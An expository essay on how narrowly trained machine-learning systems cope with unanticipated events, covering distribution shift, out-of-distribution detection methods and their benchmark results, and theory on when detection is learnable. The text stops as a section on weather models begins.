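# Whether narrowly trained machine-learning systems can handle events nobody anticipated

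## What a narrowly trained system learns, and what counts as an unanticipated event

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting a mathematical model to examples instead of writing out the rules by hand. A narrow system is a model, or a product built from models, that its makers train and test for one bounded task, such as reading X-ray images, forecasting the weather or steering a car. Some narrow systems do their task as well as a skilled person, but any of them may encounter an unanticipated event once in use. An unanticipated event is something that matters to the outcome but that the training data did not cover and the designers did not plan for. For example, a hospital delivery robot's usual corridor might be flooded.

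How a narrow system behaves during an unanticipated event affects how much a company, hospital or regulator should let it do without human review. In human review, a person checks the system's decisions before they take effect, afterwards, or only when called. Much of the system's behaviour during such events follows from how it learned its task.

### Learning from labelled examples

The usual method is supervised learning. Engineers collect examples, each of which pairs an input *x* (a photograph, say) with the right answer *y*, which they call a label ("cat"). They choose a function *f* that turns any input into an answer, and a computer adjusts the numbers inside *f* until its answers agree with the labels as closely as possible. A loss function measures the disagreement. In the simplest version a right answer costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions,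 and actions* (2021) defines the "empirical risk" of *f* as the average loss over the *n* examples:

R(f) = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + loss(f(x₂), y₂) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

If a classifier gets 20 of 1,000 photographs wrong, its empirical risk is 0.02. Training is a search for the *f* that makes this number small.

The engineers want a low loss on photographs outside their collection. The difference between the average loss on new cases and the average loss on the examples in hand is the generalisation gap, and a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits it. If engineers test a finished model on *n* examples that played no part in its training, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) with a probability of at most δ. For 10,000 test photographs and a δ of 5%, the formula gives 0.012. A classifier that errs on 2% of those photographs therefore has a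 true error rate of no more than about 3.2%, with 95% confidence. This is a strong guarantee for one that requires no knowledge of what the photographs show.

The theorem holds only if the new cases come from the same source as the test examples or, in statistical terms, from the same distribution. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) gives the example of medical records, which may count as one distribution if the patients belong to the same demographic and the same hospital collected the records under the same protocol. A model used at a second hospital may well keep working, but the theorem no longer covers it. Researchers call an input from the same source in-distribution, and one from a different source or population out-of-distribution (OOD). *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) points out that the common practice of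 training on one part of a dataset and testing on another assumes that the inputs in actual use will also follow that distribution.

Even when the source stays the same, the guarantee covers only the average loss. If one frame in 100,000 from a car's camera shows an overturned lorry, and the model gets every such frame wrong, these errors raise its overall error rate by 0.001 of a percentage point. A random test set of 10,000 frames would also have about a 90% chance of containing no overturned lorry. A rare event can therefore be very harmful yet barely affect the average loss that engineers minimise. They can penalise some errors more heavily, but only for events that somebody has thought of.

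### Why a two-class model always answers

A model that sorts photographs into dogs and cats computes a score for each of the two classes. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into percentages: it raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of both. With a score of 6 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", the share for "dog" is

e⁶ / (e⁶ + e¹) = 403.4 / (403.4 + 2.7) = 0.993

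and the output is "dog", with 99.3% confidence. No step in this calculation depends on there being an animal in the picture. If a photograph of an airplane happens to produce scores of 6 and 1, the output is again "dog" at 99.3%, because the two shares have to add up to 100% and there is no share for anything else. Softmax also discards the general level of the scores and keeps only the difference between them. Scores of −4 and −9 give 99.3% as well, although two such low scores might be a hint that the picture resembles neither animal.

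The airplane example comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which also explains how the score can be so lopsided. Training favours visual features that separate cats from dogs, and an airplane may happen to have some of them. Features that separate both animals from aircraft would not lower the loss on any training example, so training does not push the model to learn them. The 99.3% is best understood to mean that if the photograph shows a dog or a cat, it is almost certainly a dog. It is not the probability that the photograph shows a dog, although the way it is displayed will usually invite that reading. Research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means flagging unfamiliar inputs, is largely a search for a better warning signal than this percentage.

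### Ways for a new case to be unfamiliar

An airplane shown to a pet classifier is an example of semantic shift, because the input belongs to a category for which the system has no label. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different, but the right answers are still among those the system knows. The distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The causes they list are fairly mundane: a camera mounting works loose and the images blur, one software module assumes Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit, more rain falls than the designers allowed for, or somebody imports a car designed for American roads into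 the United Kingdom.

The two shifts call for different behaviour. At night, a better model could still label every vehicle correctly. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a bicycle appearing before a system that has no concept of one. Every label the system can choose is then wrong, and the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concludes that it should make no prediction. Real events do not always involve just one kind of shift. Hodge and colleagues note that a driverless car that takes a tunnel because its planned bridge is closed may encounter either shift or both.

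Makers try to limit the problem by stating an operational design domain, the set of conditions (roads, weather, patients, devices) under which they mean the system to work. Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector to show that a system can still fail inside its domain. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for the European market. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training images may include too few examples for the model to learn the sign. The training settings with the best overall score may also happen to produce a model that misses a particular sign. Only the Chinese sign falls outside the stated conditions, so a car that stops whenever it leaves its domain would still drive past the other two without warning.

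*Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events* (Wray, Jones and Laird, 2025) defines three categories based on what the system has available when the event occurs, rather than on the distribution of the data.

- **Unfamiliar combinations of known features.** A driving system learns on North American roads, where speed limits are typically below 100 miles per hour, and then receives an instruction to drive much faster. It represents speed and everything else that matters, but has no experience of these values together. (Wray and colleagues reserve the term "out of distribution" for this category, which is narrower than the usual sense.)
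- **Features the design left out.** A lane-following system that relies on a camera, and whose training included no snow, has to follow a snowy road. The camera records the snow. The model's internal features, however, are not sufficient to make use of what the camera records.
- **Things the sensors cannot register.** A vehicle near an active volcano has no sensor that distinguishes lava from rock, and it plans a path around lava exactly as it would around rocks.

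These categories are useful in practice because they call for different remedies. More varied training might well deal with high speed and snow. It cannot deal with the lava, because two situations that produce identical sensor readings will produce identical behaviour however long the training lasts. The designers would have to add another sensor or supply the information from another source, such as an eruption warning.

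In an unfamiliar combination, each part may look normal on its own. Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022), in *AI Autonomy*, contrast a tiger, for a system whose data never included one, with a deer in a crowded city street. The system can recognize both deer and streets, and only the pairing is improbable. A check that examines one object at a time would not flag the deer.

### Noticing an event and responding to it

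Detecting that something is unfamiliar does not tell a system how to respond to it. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary hotel robot whose task is to greet guests by name. When its camera picks up a face that matches none in its memory, the robot has detected a novelty, but it must work out what kind before it can act. A stranger with luggage is probably a new guest, so the robot should ask for a name, take some pictures and learn the face. A stranger without luggage may be making a delivery, and the robot should do nothing. If the newcomer is a dog, the robot should call an employee. Liu and colleagues call this step between detection and response characterisation, and observe that it requires rich knowledge of the world. A narrow system would have difficulty meeting this requirement because its training covered only one task.

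The US military's research agency, DARPA, has run a programme on the same problem, called SAIL-ON. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes the programme's aim as developing the science needed to build and evaluate agents that are robust to novelty. Chadwick and colleagues plan to measure how well such agents detect, characterise and accommodate novelty in military settings. It makes sense to measure more than detection, because a system can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. A lane-following system might steer correctly through its first snowfall without any internal sign that snow is new. Another car might detect something new in time but have no useful action to take.

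Engineers commonly handle unanticipated events with a fallback, a preset safe action such as stopping or handing over to a person. A runtime monitor, a second system that watches the first while it works, often decides when to trigger the fallback. For example, a drone that meets conditions it wasn't designed for may fly back to base. Wray and colleagues object that a fallback has design assumptions of its own, because somebody chose in advance what should trigger it and what the safe action would be. The objection seems right, since stopping is a safe default in a car park but not on a railway crossing. Still, a crude action that suits most emergencies may prevent a good deal of harm.

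### Robustness and flexibility

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet proposes terms for how far a system's competence extends beyond its examples. "Local generalisation", or robustness, is the ability to handle new cases from a known distribution within a single task or a well-defined set of tasks, after training on a dense sample of examples. A classifier that separates cats from dogs in new photographs of the same size and format as its training photographs has this ability. "Broad generalisation", or flexibility, is the ability to handle a wide category of tasks and environments without further human help, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. Chollet's examples are a car that can drive itself anywhere and a household robot that can make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never been in. "Extreme generalisation" is the ability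 to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered before. In 2019 Chollet found this ability only in living things.

Chollet also distinguishes generalisation to situations new to the system from generalisation to situations new to both the system and its developer. If the developer knew about a situation and built in a rule to deal with it, the system's success reflects the developer's foresight, even if the situation is new to the system. Only the stricter notion therefore fits an unanticipated event. A test set from the same source as the training data measures robustness, however large it is. To measure flexibility, a tester needs tasks that the developers did not know about when they built the system.

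Chollet also wrote in 2019 that arguably no AI system had reached broad generalisation. That judgement holds less well now, at least for broadly pretrained models, which developers train on very varied data, such as internet text and images, before any specific use. ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of tests that Chollet originated, places a system in an unfamiliar game with no instructions and no stated goal. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The same article gives an example of narrow competence. With hand-written control software, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in an environment known beforehand and 0% in an unfamiliar one. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In December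 its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with a special test set-up, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

These are games, where a wrong move loses points, and general models achieved the scores. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs is no more flexible than it was in 2019. But the results make it more plausible that a narrow system could get flexibility from a broad one.

### Why some events will always be unpredicted

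One might hope to avoid the whole difficulty by listing every possible event in advance. Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that the engineers of an autonomous system cannot do this, and give five reasons:

- People will invent new objects after the system is already in use, and its owners may not install the updates.
- Developers with limited time and money leave out events that they consider unlikely.
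- A successful product spreads around the world, including to places its developers do not know.
- Conditions combine, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Thirty yes-or-no conditions already yield more than a billion, which is beyond any programme of testing.
- Criminals and other attackers look deliberately for whatever the developers did not prepare for.

The reasons are not equally strong. Developers leave out unlikely events because of cost, and a more cautious developer could include them, but no amount of spending can provide knowledge of objects that do not exist yet. The argument from combinations should not be overstated, because most combinations are harmless and a robust model will treat many of them alike. Still, the five reasons together make it very hard to argue that a long enough list would be sufficient. They do not establish how often unpredicted events will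 occur or how much damage they will cause, and any decision to let a system act alone depends on both.

Marron and colleagues also formally define an object, event or state as unexpected for a given system if the system has no representation of the relevant concept, or if it has one but cannot connect what it encounters with that concept while running. The bicycle from the earlier example meets the first condition, and a pedestrian in a carnival costume might meet the second.

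Marron and colleagues also make the more hopeful claim that a system can handle an event nobody predicted. In Japan in 2011, motorists who came upon a tsunami wave made U-turns and drove away. Marron and colleagues suppose that some of them never saw the wave and copied the cars in front. They recommend building in similar general rules, such as getting away from danger, slowing down when the situation makes no sense, and asking for help. A factory vehicle blocked by a large unknown object might nudge it to find out whether it is an empty cardboard box.

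Such rules can cover events that appear on no list, but they depend on the system classifying its sensor data as "danger" or "not understood", and the dog-and-cat classifier failed at this step. Marron and colleagues compiled their recommendations from discussions with scientists and professionals and from a workshop for students, and they report no experiment with them.

### The main positions

People who have thought about these limits draw different conclusions from them, some of which are compatible with one another.

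One view is that the training objective itself does not make a system learn broadly. Li and colleagues hold that a classifier trained only on its own categories cannot be expected to recognise anything outside them, and that this problem has no simple fix.

Others think broader training or an added monitor can supply what narrow training lacks. Wray and colleagues propose a general-purpose layer that would help the system choose how to make a decision. They modelled the layer on the way people quickly judge whether a situation is new, urgent or beyond their control, but have not yet built it.

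A third view judges a system by the total harm it causes, so odd failures matter little if the overall toll is lower than the toll from humans doing the same task. In an NPR interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), the physician Jonathan Slotkin compares the more than 100 deaths a day on American roads with safety data from the driverless-car company Waymo, and regards the technology as a public health breakthrough.

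The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes* that a person has to stay in the loop because the supply of unusual cases is endless. He gives the example of the Boeing 747 on which he wrote the essay, where an autopilot did most of the flying but a human crew was still in the cockpit.

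## Image classifiers asked to flag what they have never seen

Most out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods compute an unfamiliarity score from the internal values of a trained image classifier. Li and colleagues argue that no such score can be reliable if the classifier learned only its own categories. The score may show that a picture produces unusual internal values, or that the choice between two labels is close, but neither shows that the picture comes from outside the training data. Later studies support much of this argument, although a good part of it does not apply to classifiers built on broad pretraining.

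### Two kinds of score

An image classifier processes a picture in layers. The second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers called features, typically 512 to 2,048 of them. The last layer combines the features into one score per category, called a logit. Most detectors use either the logits or the features, and engineers can add these detectors without retraining the classifier.

The best-known detector of the first kind uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP). It takes the largest of the percentages that softmax produces:

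s(x) = max over c of p(c | x)

Here p(c | x) is the share that picture *x* receives for category *c*. The detector flags the picture if s(x) is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a picture that gets 55% for "dog" and 45% for "cat" is flagged, and one that gets 99.3% for "dog" passes. Some variants instead use the largest logit, which preserves the overall level of the scores that softmax discards. Li and colleagues note that the plain version is still competitive with more elaborate successors.

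Detectors of the second kind measure how far a picture's features lie from those of the training pictures. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which engineers compute in three steps. They average the features of all training pictures in each category *c*, which gives a centre μ_c. They then calculate a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together. For a new picture with features e(x), they compute the distance to every centre and keep the smallest:

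d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ converts each deviation into units of normal variation. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A picture 5 units from the centre on the first feature has a distance of 5²/1² = 25. If it is 5 units off on the second instead, the distance is 5²/10² = 0.25, because pictures of that category often vary by this much. The detector flags pictures with a large distance.

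### How researchers grade a detector

A detector's results depend on its threshold, so researchers often use a measure that does not require one. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random unfamiliar picture gets a higher strangeness score than a random familiar one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If three familiar pictures have strangeness scores of 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar pictures score 3 and 5, the unfamiliar picture scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

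Anyone who uses a detector has to choose a threshold. The false-positive rate at 95% (FPR95) is the share of unfamiliar pictures that get through when the threshold is set to let 95% of familiar pictures through. The name is confusing because "positive" here means "accepted as familiar". At an FPR95 of 60%, the detector misses 60% of the unfamiliar pictures and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones.

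### Familiar and unfamiliar pictures with the same score

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common type of network, on small photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test pictures correctly. When they gave it photographs of dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. In a plot of the features, the dogs almost entirely overlapped the cats, probably because most dogs share the features that distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks.

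In a similar experiment, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with nearly the same confidence as it had for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the dogs from the trucks.

Li and colleagues found that the problem extends beyond these toy networks to ones trained on ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects that each have their own category, so a network can reasonably give them low confidence. Confidence scores separated these familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks also often gave high confidence to pictures of striped patterns, for which ImageNet has no category, and every logit-based score performed close to chance on them.

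The underlying mistake is to treat doubt about which label is right as doubt about whether any label is right. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested how well the MSP score, a classifier's highest softmax probability, separates unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones. Its average AUROC was 0.907 when the classifier had labelled the familiar pictures correctly and 0.677 when it had mislabelled them. MSP also distinguished the classifier's mistakes from its correct answers on familiar pictures fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.848. It is therefore a reasonable detector of likely errors on known categories and useful for some kinds of human review, but it will not flag an unfamiliar picture that closely resembles one known category.

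Li and colleagues' broadest test covered 14 ImageNet models and drew unfamiliar pictures from a texture collection, a collection of plant and animal photographs, and ImageNet-OOD, a set of ordinary photographs from categories outside the 1,000 used in training. When set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the MSP score missed an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar ones (its FPR95), and the three other logit-based scores also averaged over 60%. Suppose a camera takes 10,000 pictures, 10 of which show something unfamiliar. A detector with the MSP score's error rates would raise about 500 false alarms and catch about three of the ten. A person reviewing the alarms would find about one real case in every 150.

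### What a detector could do with the answers

A detector may score poorly because the features lack the necessary information or because it doesn't use information they contain. To find out which, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a simple linear classifier, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar pictures in advance. The oracle still made errors on the harder collections, and Li and colleagues consider these errors unavoidable for any method that uses the same features.

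Li and colleagues then tested whether ordinary detectors fail to use information that the features contain. They used principal component analysis, which reduces the features to a few main directions of variation. When they used the unfamiliar pictures to help choose the directions, and kept only the number of directions that worked best, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the 32 directions that were best for detecting ImageNet-OOD made the same detector worse at detecting textures, plants and animals. A designer who does not know what the unfamiliar pictures will look like therefore cannot know which directions to keep.

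Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much this matters. They fitted detectors on familiar pictures and known unfamiliar ones. They then tested each detector separately on other unfamiliar pictures from the same collection and on unfamiliar pictures from a collection not used in fitting. The table gives the average AUROC for a linear detector that reads all the features and for a distance-based score that needs no unfamiliar examples.

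| Familiar pictures | No fitting on unfamiliar pictures | Fitted, same collection | Fitted, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 0.891 | 0.989 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 categories) | 0.808 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, most of the apparent gain disappeared when the unfamiliar pictures came from a new collection. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse than the one that had used no unfamiliar examples. Lee and Kang conclude that such detectors largely learn to recognise a particular collection rather than novelty in general. Replacing the linear detector with a small neural network raised the same-collection score on ImageNet only to 0.991 and slightly lowered the score on new collections. The linear detector's simplicity therefore does not seem to explain the result.

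An AUROC of 0.989 suggests that, on the usual ImageNet test collections, the features nearly always contain information that distinguishes the unfamiliar pictures. If so, the complete overlap of cats and dogs is an extreme case, and the more common problem is that nobody knows beforehand which features to watch. This is especially a problem for unanticipated events, since by definition no examples of them are available for fitting.

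Detectors sometimes get bad results because the supposedly unfamiliar images were in their training data. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated a detector for scanned documents whose AUROC was 0.326, much worse than guessing. The test counted office memos as unfamiliar, but the training data included memos, so the detector was correct to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Balachandran also checked 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image collections for this fault. The check gave a warning for only one pair, which seemed to be difficult rather than faulty. The dog experiment does not have this fault either, because the network's training included no dogs.

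With the fault corrected, Balachandran found the same gap as Li and colleagues. Across 19 settings with documents, text and other data, a detector trained with the answers reached an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector trained without them matched it.

### Proposed repairs

Combining the two kinds of score might catch cases that either one alone would miss. Li and colleagues added the MSP score to the Mahalanobis distance and found that the sum helped some models detect textures but had no clear advantage for ImageNet-OOD or for plants and animals. Logits are calculated from features, so a dog with the same features as a cat also has the same logits.

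#### Training with examples of the unfamiliar

Outlier exposure changes the training itself. Engineers add a second collection of pictures that belong to none of the categories, and train the classifier to be undecided about them. The training loss becomes

loss = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over familiar pictures + α × average of ℓ(f(x′), u) over outliers

where ℓ measures the disagreement between the classifier's output and its target. The target *u* gives every category the same share, so with ten categories it is 10% for each. The number α sets how much the outliers count.

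Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on the ten categories of CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with outlier exposure. The second was better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar picture, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. Outlier exposure also reduced accuracy by more than 10% under covariate shift, when pictures of the same ten categories came from other collections or had been artificially degraded. Training a network to give uncertain predictions for a wide range of pictures apparently makes it worse at recognizing familiar things after harmless changes. A driving system trained this way could be better at detecting strange objects but worse at recognizing ordinary cars in fog.

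The benefit for detection is also uneven. *AOE* (2026), a paper on how to label outliers during training, reports results for standard outlier exposure on CIFAR-100. The AUROC was 0.999 when the unfamiliar pictures came from Tiny ImageNet, 0.767 when they came from CIFAR-10, and between 0.78 and 0.85 for four other collections. One would expect a near-perfect score on only one source if the classifier had learned to recognise that source, as Lee and Kang's detectors did.

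Another option is to give the classifier an extra category for "anything else", which at least makes a right answer possible. Li and colleagues consider this the most natural way to correct the basic fault, but found that it works only if the examples in the extra category resemble what turns up later. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra category, but not reliably hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. Things in the extra category share no common appearance that a network could learn from a few examples. The method might work well in a factory where only a handful of foreign objects ever reach the conveyor belt. Li and colleagues give driving as a case where it would not, because the unfamiliar things are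 different each time.

#### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

Some researchers distinguish uncertainty that comes from ambiguous data from uncertainty that comes from having too little of it. The latter is called epistemic uncertainty. To estimate it, engineers can train an ensemble, which is a set of networks that differ in their random starting values, and measure how much the networks disagree. Bayesian methods do something similar with a probability distribution over all the settings a network might have. Both divide the total uncertainty in the same way:

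total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the individual networks + disagreement between them

Networks trained on the same pictures are supposed to agree about familiar things and disagree about strange ones. Li and colleagues object that the disagreement depends on the amount of training data. As the number of cat and dog pictures grows, fewer network settings remain plausible and the networks converge. With unlimited data, they would agree about everything, including an airplane, even though they had never seen one. Li and colleagues found this pattern in a Bayesian classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached the level of a single ordinary network.

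The argument is strongest for systems with plenty of data. Ensembles may still be useful in fields where examples are scarce, such as rare diseases, but even there the models disagree about which known label to choose.

#### Models of the data itself

A generative model learns how likely each possible picture is, p(x), without regard to categories, so it can be used to flag unlikely pictures. But a low p(x) is not enough to show that a picture is unfamiliar. By Bayes' rule, the probability that *x* is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x), and a model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator.

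A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows that, without a model of the unfamiliar data, improving the model of the familiar data can make a detector worse. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Under a perfect model of the familiar data, −2 and 2 are equally unlikely, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. A detector that flags values unlikely under this model has an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, whose bell curve sits far to the left of all the data, assigns lower probability to larger values throughout. Using it raises the AUROC to 0.921, the best possible for these two curves. Li and colleagues also saw this effect with real features, where detection improved steadily as they deliberately degraded a statistical model of ImageNet features.

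How unlikely a picture is also depends on which details count. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and only 10 of cat. A model that captures how often each breed occurs would give any particular dog a hundredth of the probability of any particular cat, and a detector based on it would treat dogs as strange. Detectors based on large modern models can fail too. One used a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, trained on ImageNet, and it failed badly at flagging pictures of textures as unfamiliar. When Li and colleagues added noise to texture pictures, the model often restored them accurately even though it had not trained on them. The detector relied on unfamiliar pictures being restored poorly, so the model's ability to generalise removed the signal it needed.

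### Larger models and broader training

Li and colleagues concede that extensive pretraining on many categories generally improves detection. A network trained to represent many kinds of things learns more features, and some of them may distinguish a dog from a cat even if the final task does not require it. The largest model they tested, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, learned from internet-scale data without labels. With the MSP score, its FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD was 56%, compared with 83% for a ResNet-18. With the best of the four logit-based scores, its FPR95 fell to 45%.

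This is progress, but a detector that misses 45% of unfamiliar pictures is still a weak basis for acting without review. Even for this model, the oracle's error was over 5%, and it had fallen very slowly as models grew. Li and colleagues also found that the best practical detector did much worse than the oracle at every model size.

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They used DINOv3, a newer family of pretrained image models, without modifying it. Their detector measured a simplified Mahalanobis distance from a single centre for all familiar pictures, so it needed no category labels. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, the largest of three model sizes reached an AUROC of 0.970. No earlier label-free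 method in their comparison exceeded 0.83 on this pair, which is difficult because both collections contain similar small photographs.

Barkley and colleagues also tried two collections designed to be hard to distinguish from ImageNet. On SSB-hard, the AUROC rose from 0.714 for the smallest model to 0.795 and then 0.865 for the largest. On NINCO, it rose from 0.700 to 0.800 and then 0.908. With the largest model, a much more elaborate detector did about as well as the simple distance, and they conclude that feature quality matters more than the choice of detector. Even so, an AUROC of 0.865 on SSB-hard means that the detector rates the familiar picture as stranger than the unfamiliar one in more than one pair out of eight.

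Neither result contradicts the central claim of Li and colleagues, which concerns classifiers that learned only their own categories. The DINOv3 features come from much broader training, and their success is evidence that broad training supplies what the narrow task leaves out. But the test pictures may not have been entirely unfamiliar to broadly trained models. Li and colleagues found that detection jumped in models whose pretraining had included ImageNet-21K, a larger collection from which the "unfamiliar" categories of ImageNet-OOD were taken, while accuracy on the familiar categories hardly changed. A broadly pretrained model may therefore flag a dog because its earlier training included dogs. This is useful in practice, but a good benchmark score then gives less assurance that the model can flag things that were also missing from its pretraining data.

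### Accuracy as a guide to detection

Many engineers cannot use a very large model and must use a conventional one. They might hope that a more accurate classifier will also be better at detecting unfamiliar pictures, as some earlier research found. Krumpl and colleagues tested this with 56 classifiers that shared a design (ResNet-50) and training pictures (ImageNet) and differed only in how they were trained. They paired each classifier with each of 21 detectors and tested the pairs on eight collections of unfamiliar pictures.

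Detection improved as classifiers became more accurate, up to the 76.2% accuracy of the standard training method. Above that level it declined, slightly on average but markedly for some detectors. The correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38 in the lower range and −0.08 in the upper range. Several modern training methods make classifiers more accurate by blending two pictures into one or pasting a piece of one into another. According to Krumpl and colleagues, these methods also compress the features, so familiar and unfamiliar pictures overlap more.

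The particular combination of classifier and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in results, far more than the choice of either alone. SCALE, the detector with the best average rank, was excellent with some classifiers and mediocre with others. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, ranked second and was more consistent. Many detectors did best with the standard training method, probably because their inventors had developed them on it. A company that updates its classifier to improve accuracy should therefore retest its detector.

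The study's main limitation is that it covers only one network design, although Krumpl and colleagues got similar results in a preliminary check with a different type of network.

### When detection is possible in principle

All these experiments test particular methods, and a better one might still be found. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) used the standard mathematical theory of learning to study what any method could achieve. They gave an extended treatment in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

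In their framework, an algorithm receives *n* familiar examples and produces a rule *h* that either assigns a known label to an input or flags it. During use, a share α of the inputs is unfamiliar. The expected error of the rule is

R(h) = (1 − α) × R_in(h) + α × R_out(h)

where R_in is its error on familiar inputs and R_out its error on unfamiliar ones. Detection counts as learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error that any available rule could achieve, given enough familiar examples. It has to do so for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration. For ordinary classification, a comparable guarantee can hold whatever the data look like. Fang and colleagues proved that for detection it cannot.

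One reason is overlap, meaning that some inputs could come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar data. Suppose that blurred grey pictures make up 10% of the familiar data and 50% of the unfamiliar data, and that α is the share of all inputs that are unfamiliar. Flagging all the blurred grey pictures adds (1 − α) × 0.10 to the error, and accepting them all adds α × 0.50, so flagging is better if α is greater than one sixth. But the training examples are the same whether α is 1% or 40%, and they contain no information about what the unfamiliar data look like, so collecting more familiar pictures cannot show which choice is better.

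Removing the overlap is not enough, because a finite set of examples always leaves gaps where an unfamiliar input might lie. Fang and colleagues showed that for ordinary neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extended the negative result to every algorithm, including those that can use as many examples as they need.

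Garov and Chaudhuri also found reasonable conditions under which detection is possible. One is that every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from all familiar ones. A detector can then accept an input if it lies within τ of a training example and flag it otherwise. This rule never accepts anything unfamiliar, and its false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate. If the familiar data also occupy a region of limited size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough. That number may be impractically large, because covering a region to within a fixed distance takes exponentially more points as dimensions are added. Detection is also possible without this separation if the familiar and unfamiliar sources do not overlap and the probability of each changes smoothly.

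Fang and colleagues describe a more general condition called compatibility. For given familiar data, there must be a single rule that is close to the best possible both on the familiar inputs and on every kind of unfamiliar input that might occur. If there are finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when this condition holds. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere, but that detection is achievable for images if the unfamiliar ones differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style.

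The theorems concern guarantees over whole classes of situations. A detector may still work in a particular case, since real data may be much easier to handle than the worst case. The theorems are most helpful for deciding what an engineer would have to show before relying on a detector, namely that there is a gap, or something like it, between the familiar inputs and the events that matter.

A detector that reads a network's features needs a gap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar images. Garov and Chaudhuri note that a suitably trained network can create this gap. Narrow training can also remove it. A person can tell photographs of dogs and cats apart at a glance, but in the network that learned only airplanes, cats and trucks, the two had almost the same features. Adding more photographs of cats to its training set would not have separated them.

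## Weather models and storms stronger than any they were trained on

A weather model outputs numbers such as temperatures and pressures, which can exceed every value in its training data, whereas an image classifier cannot output a category that its makers left out. An exceptional hurricane is also a stronger version of a familiar kind of event. Weather is therefore a good place to look for evidence that narrow systems can extrapolate.

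### Equations and examples

Weather services have long relied on physics-based models. These use equations to calculate how wind, moisture and heat move through the atmosphere, as Michigan Public (2025) describes for the American Global Forecast System (GFS). The equations apply to any storm, including one stronger than any on record, although the models have to approximate processes too small for their grid.

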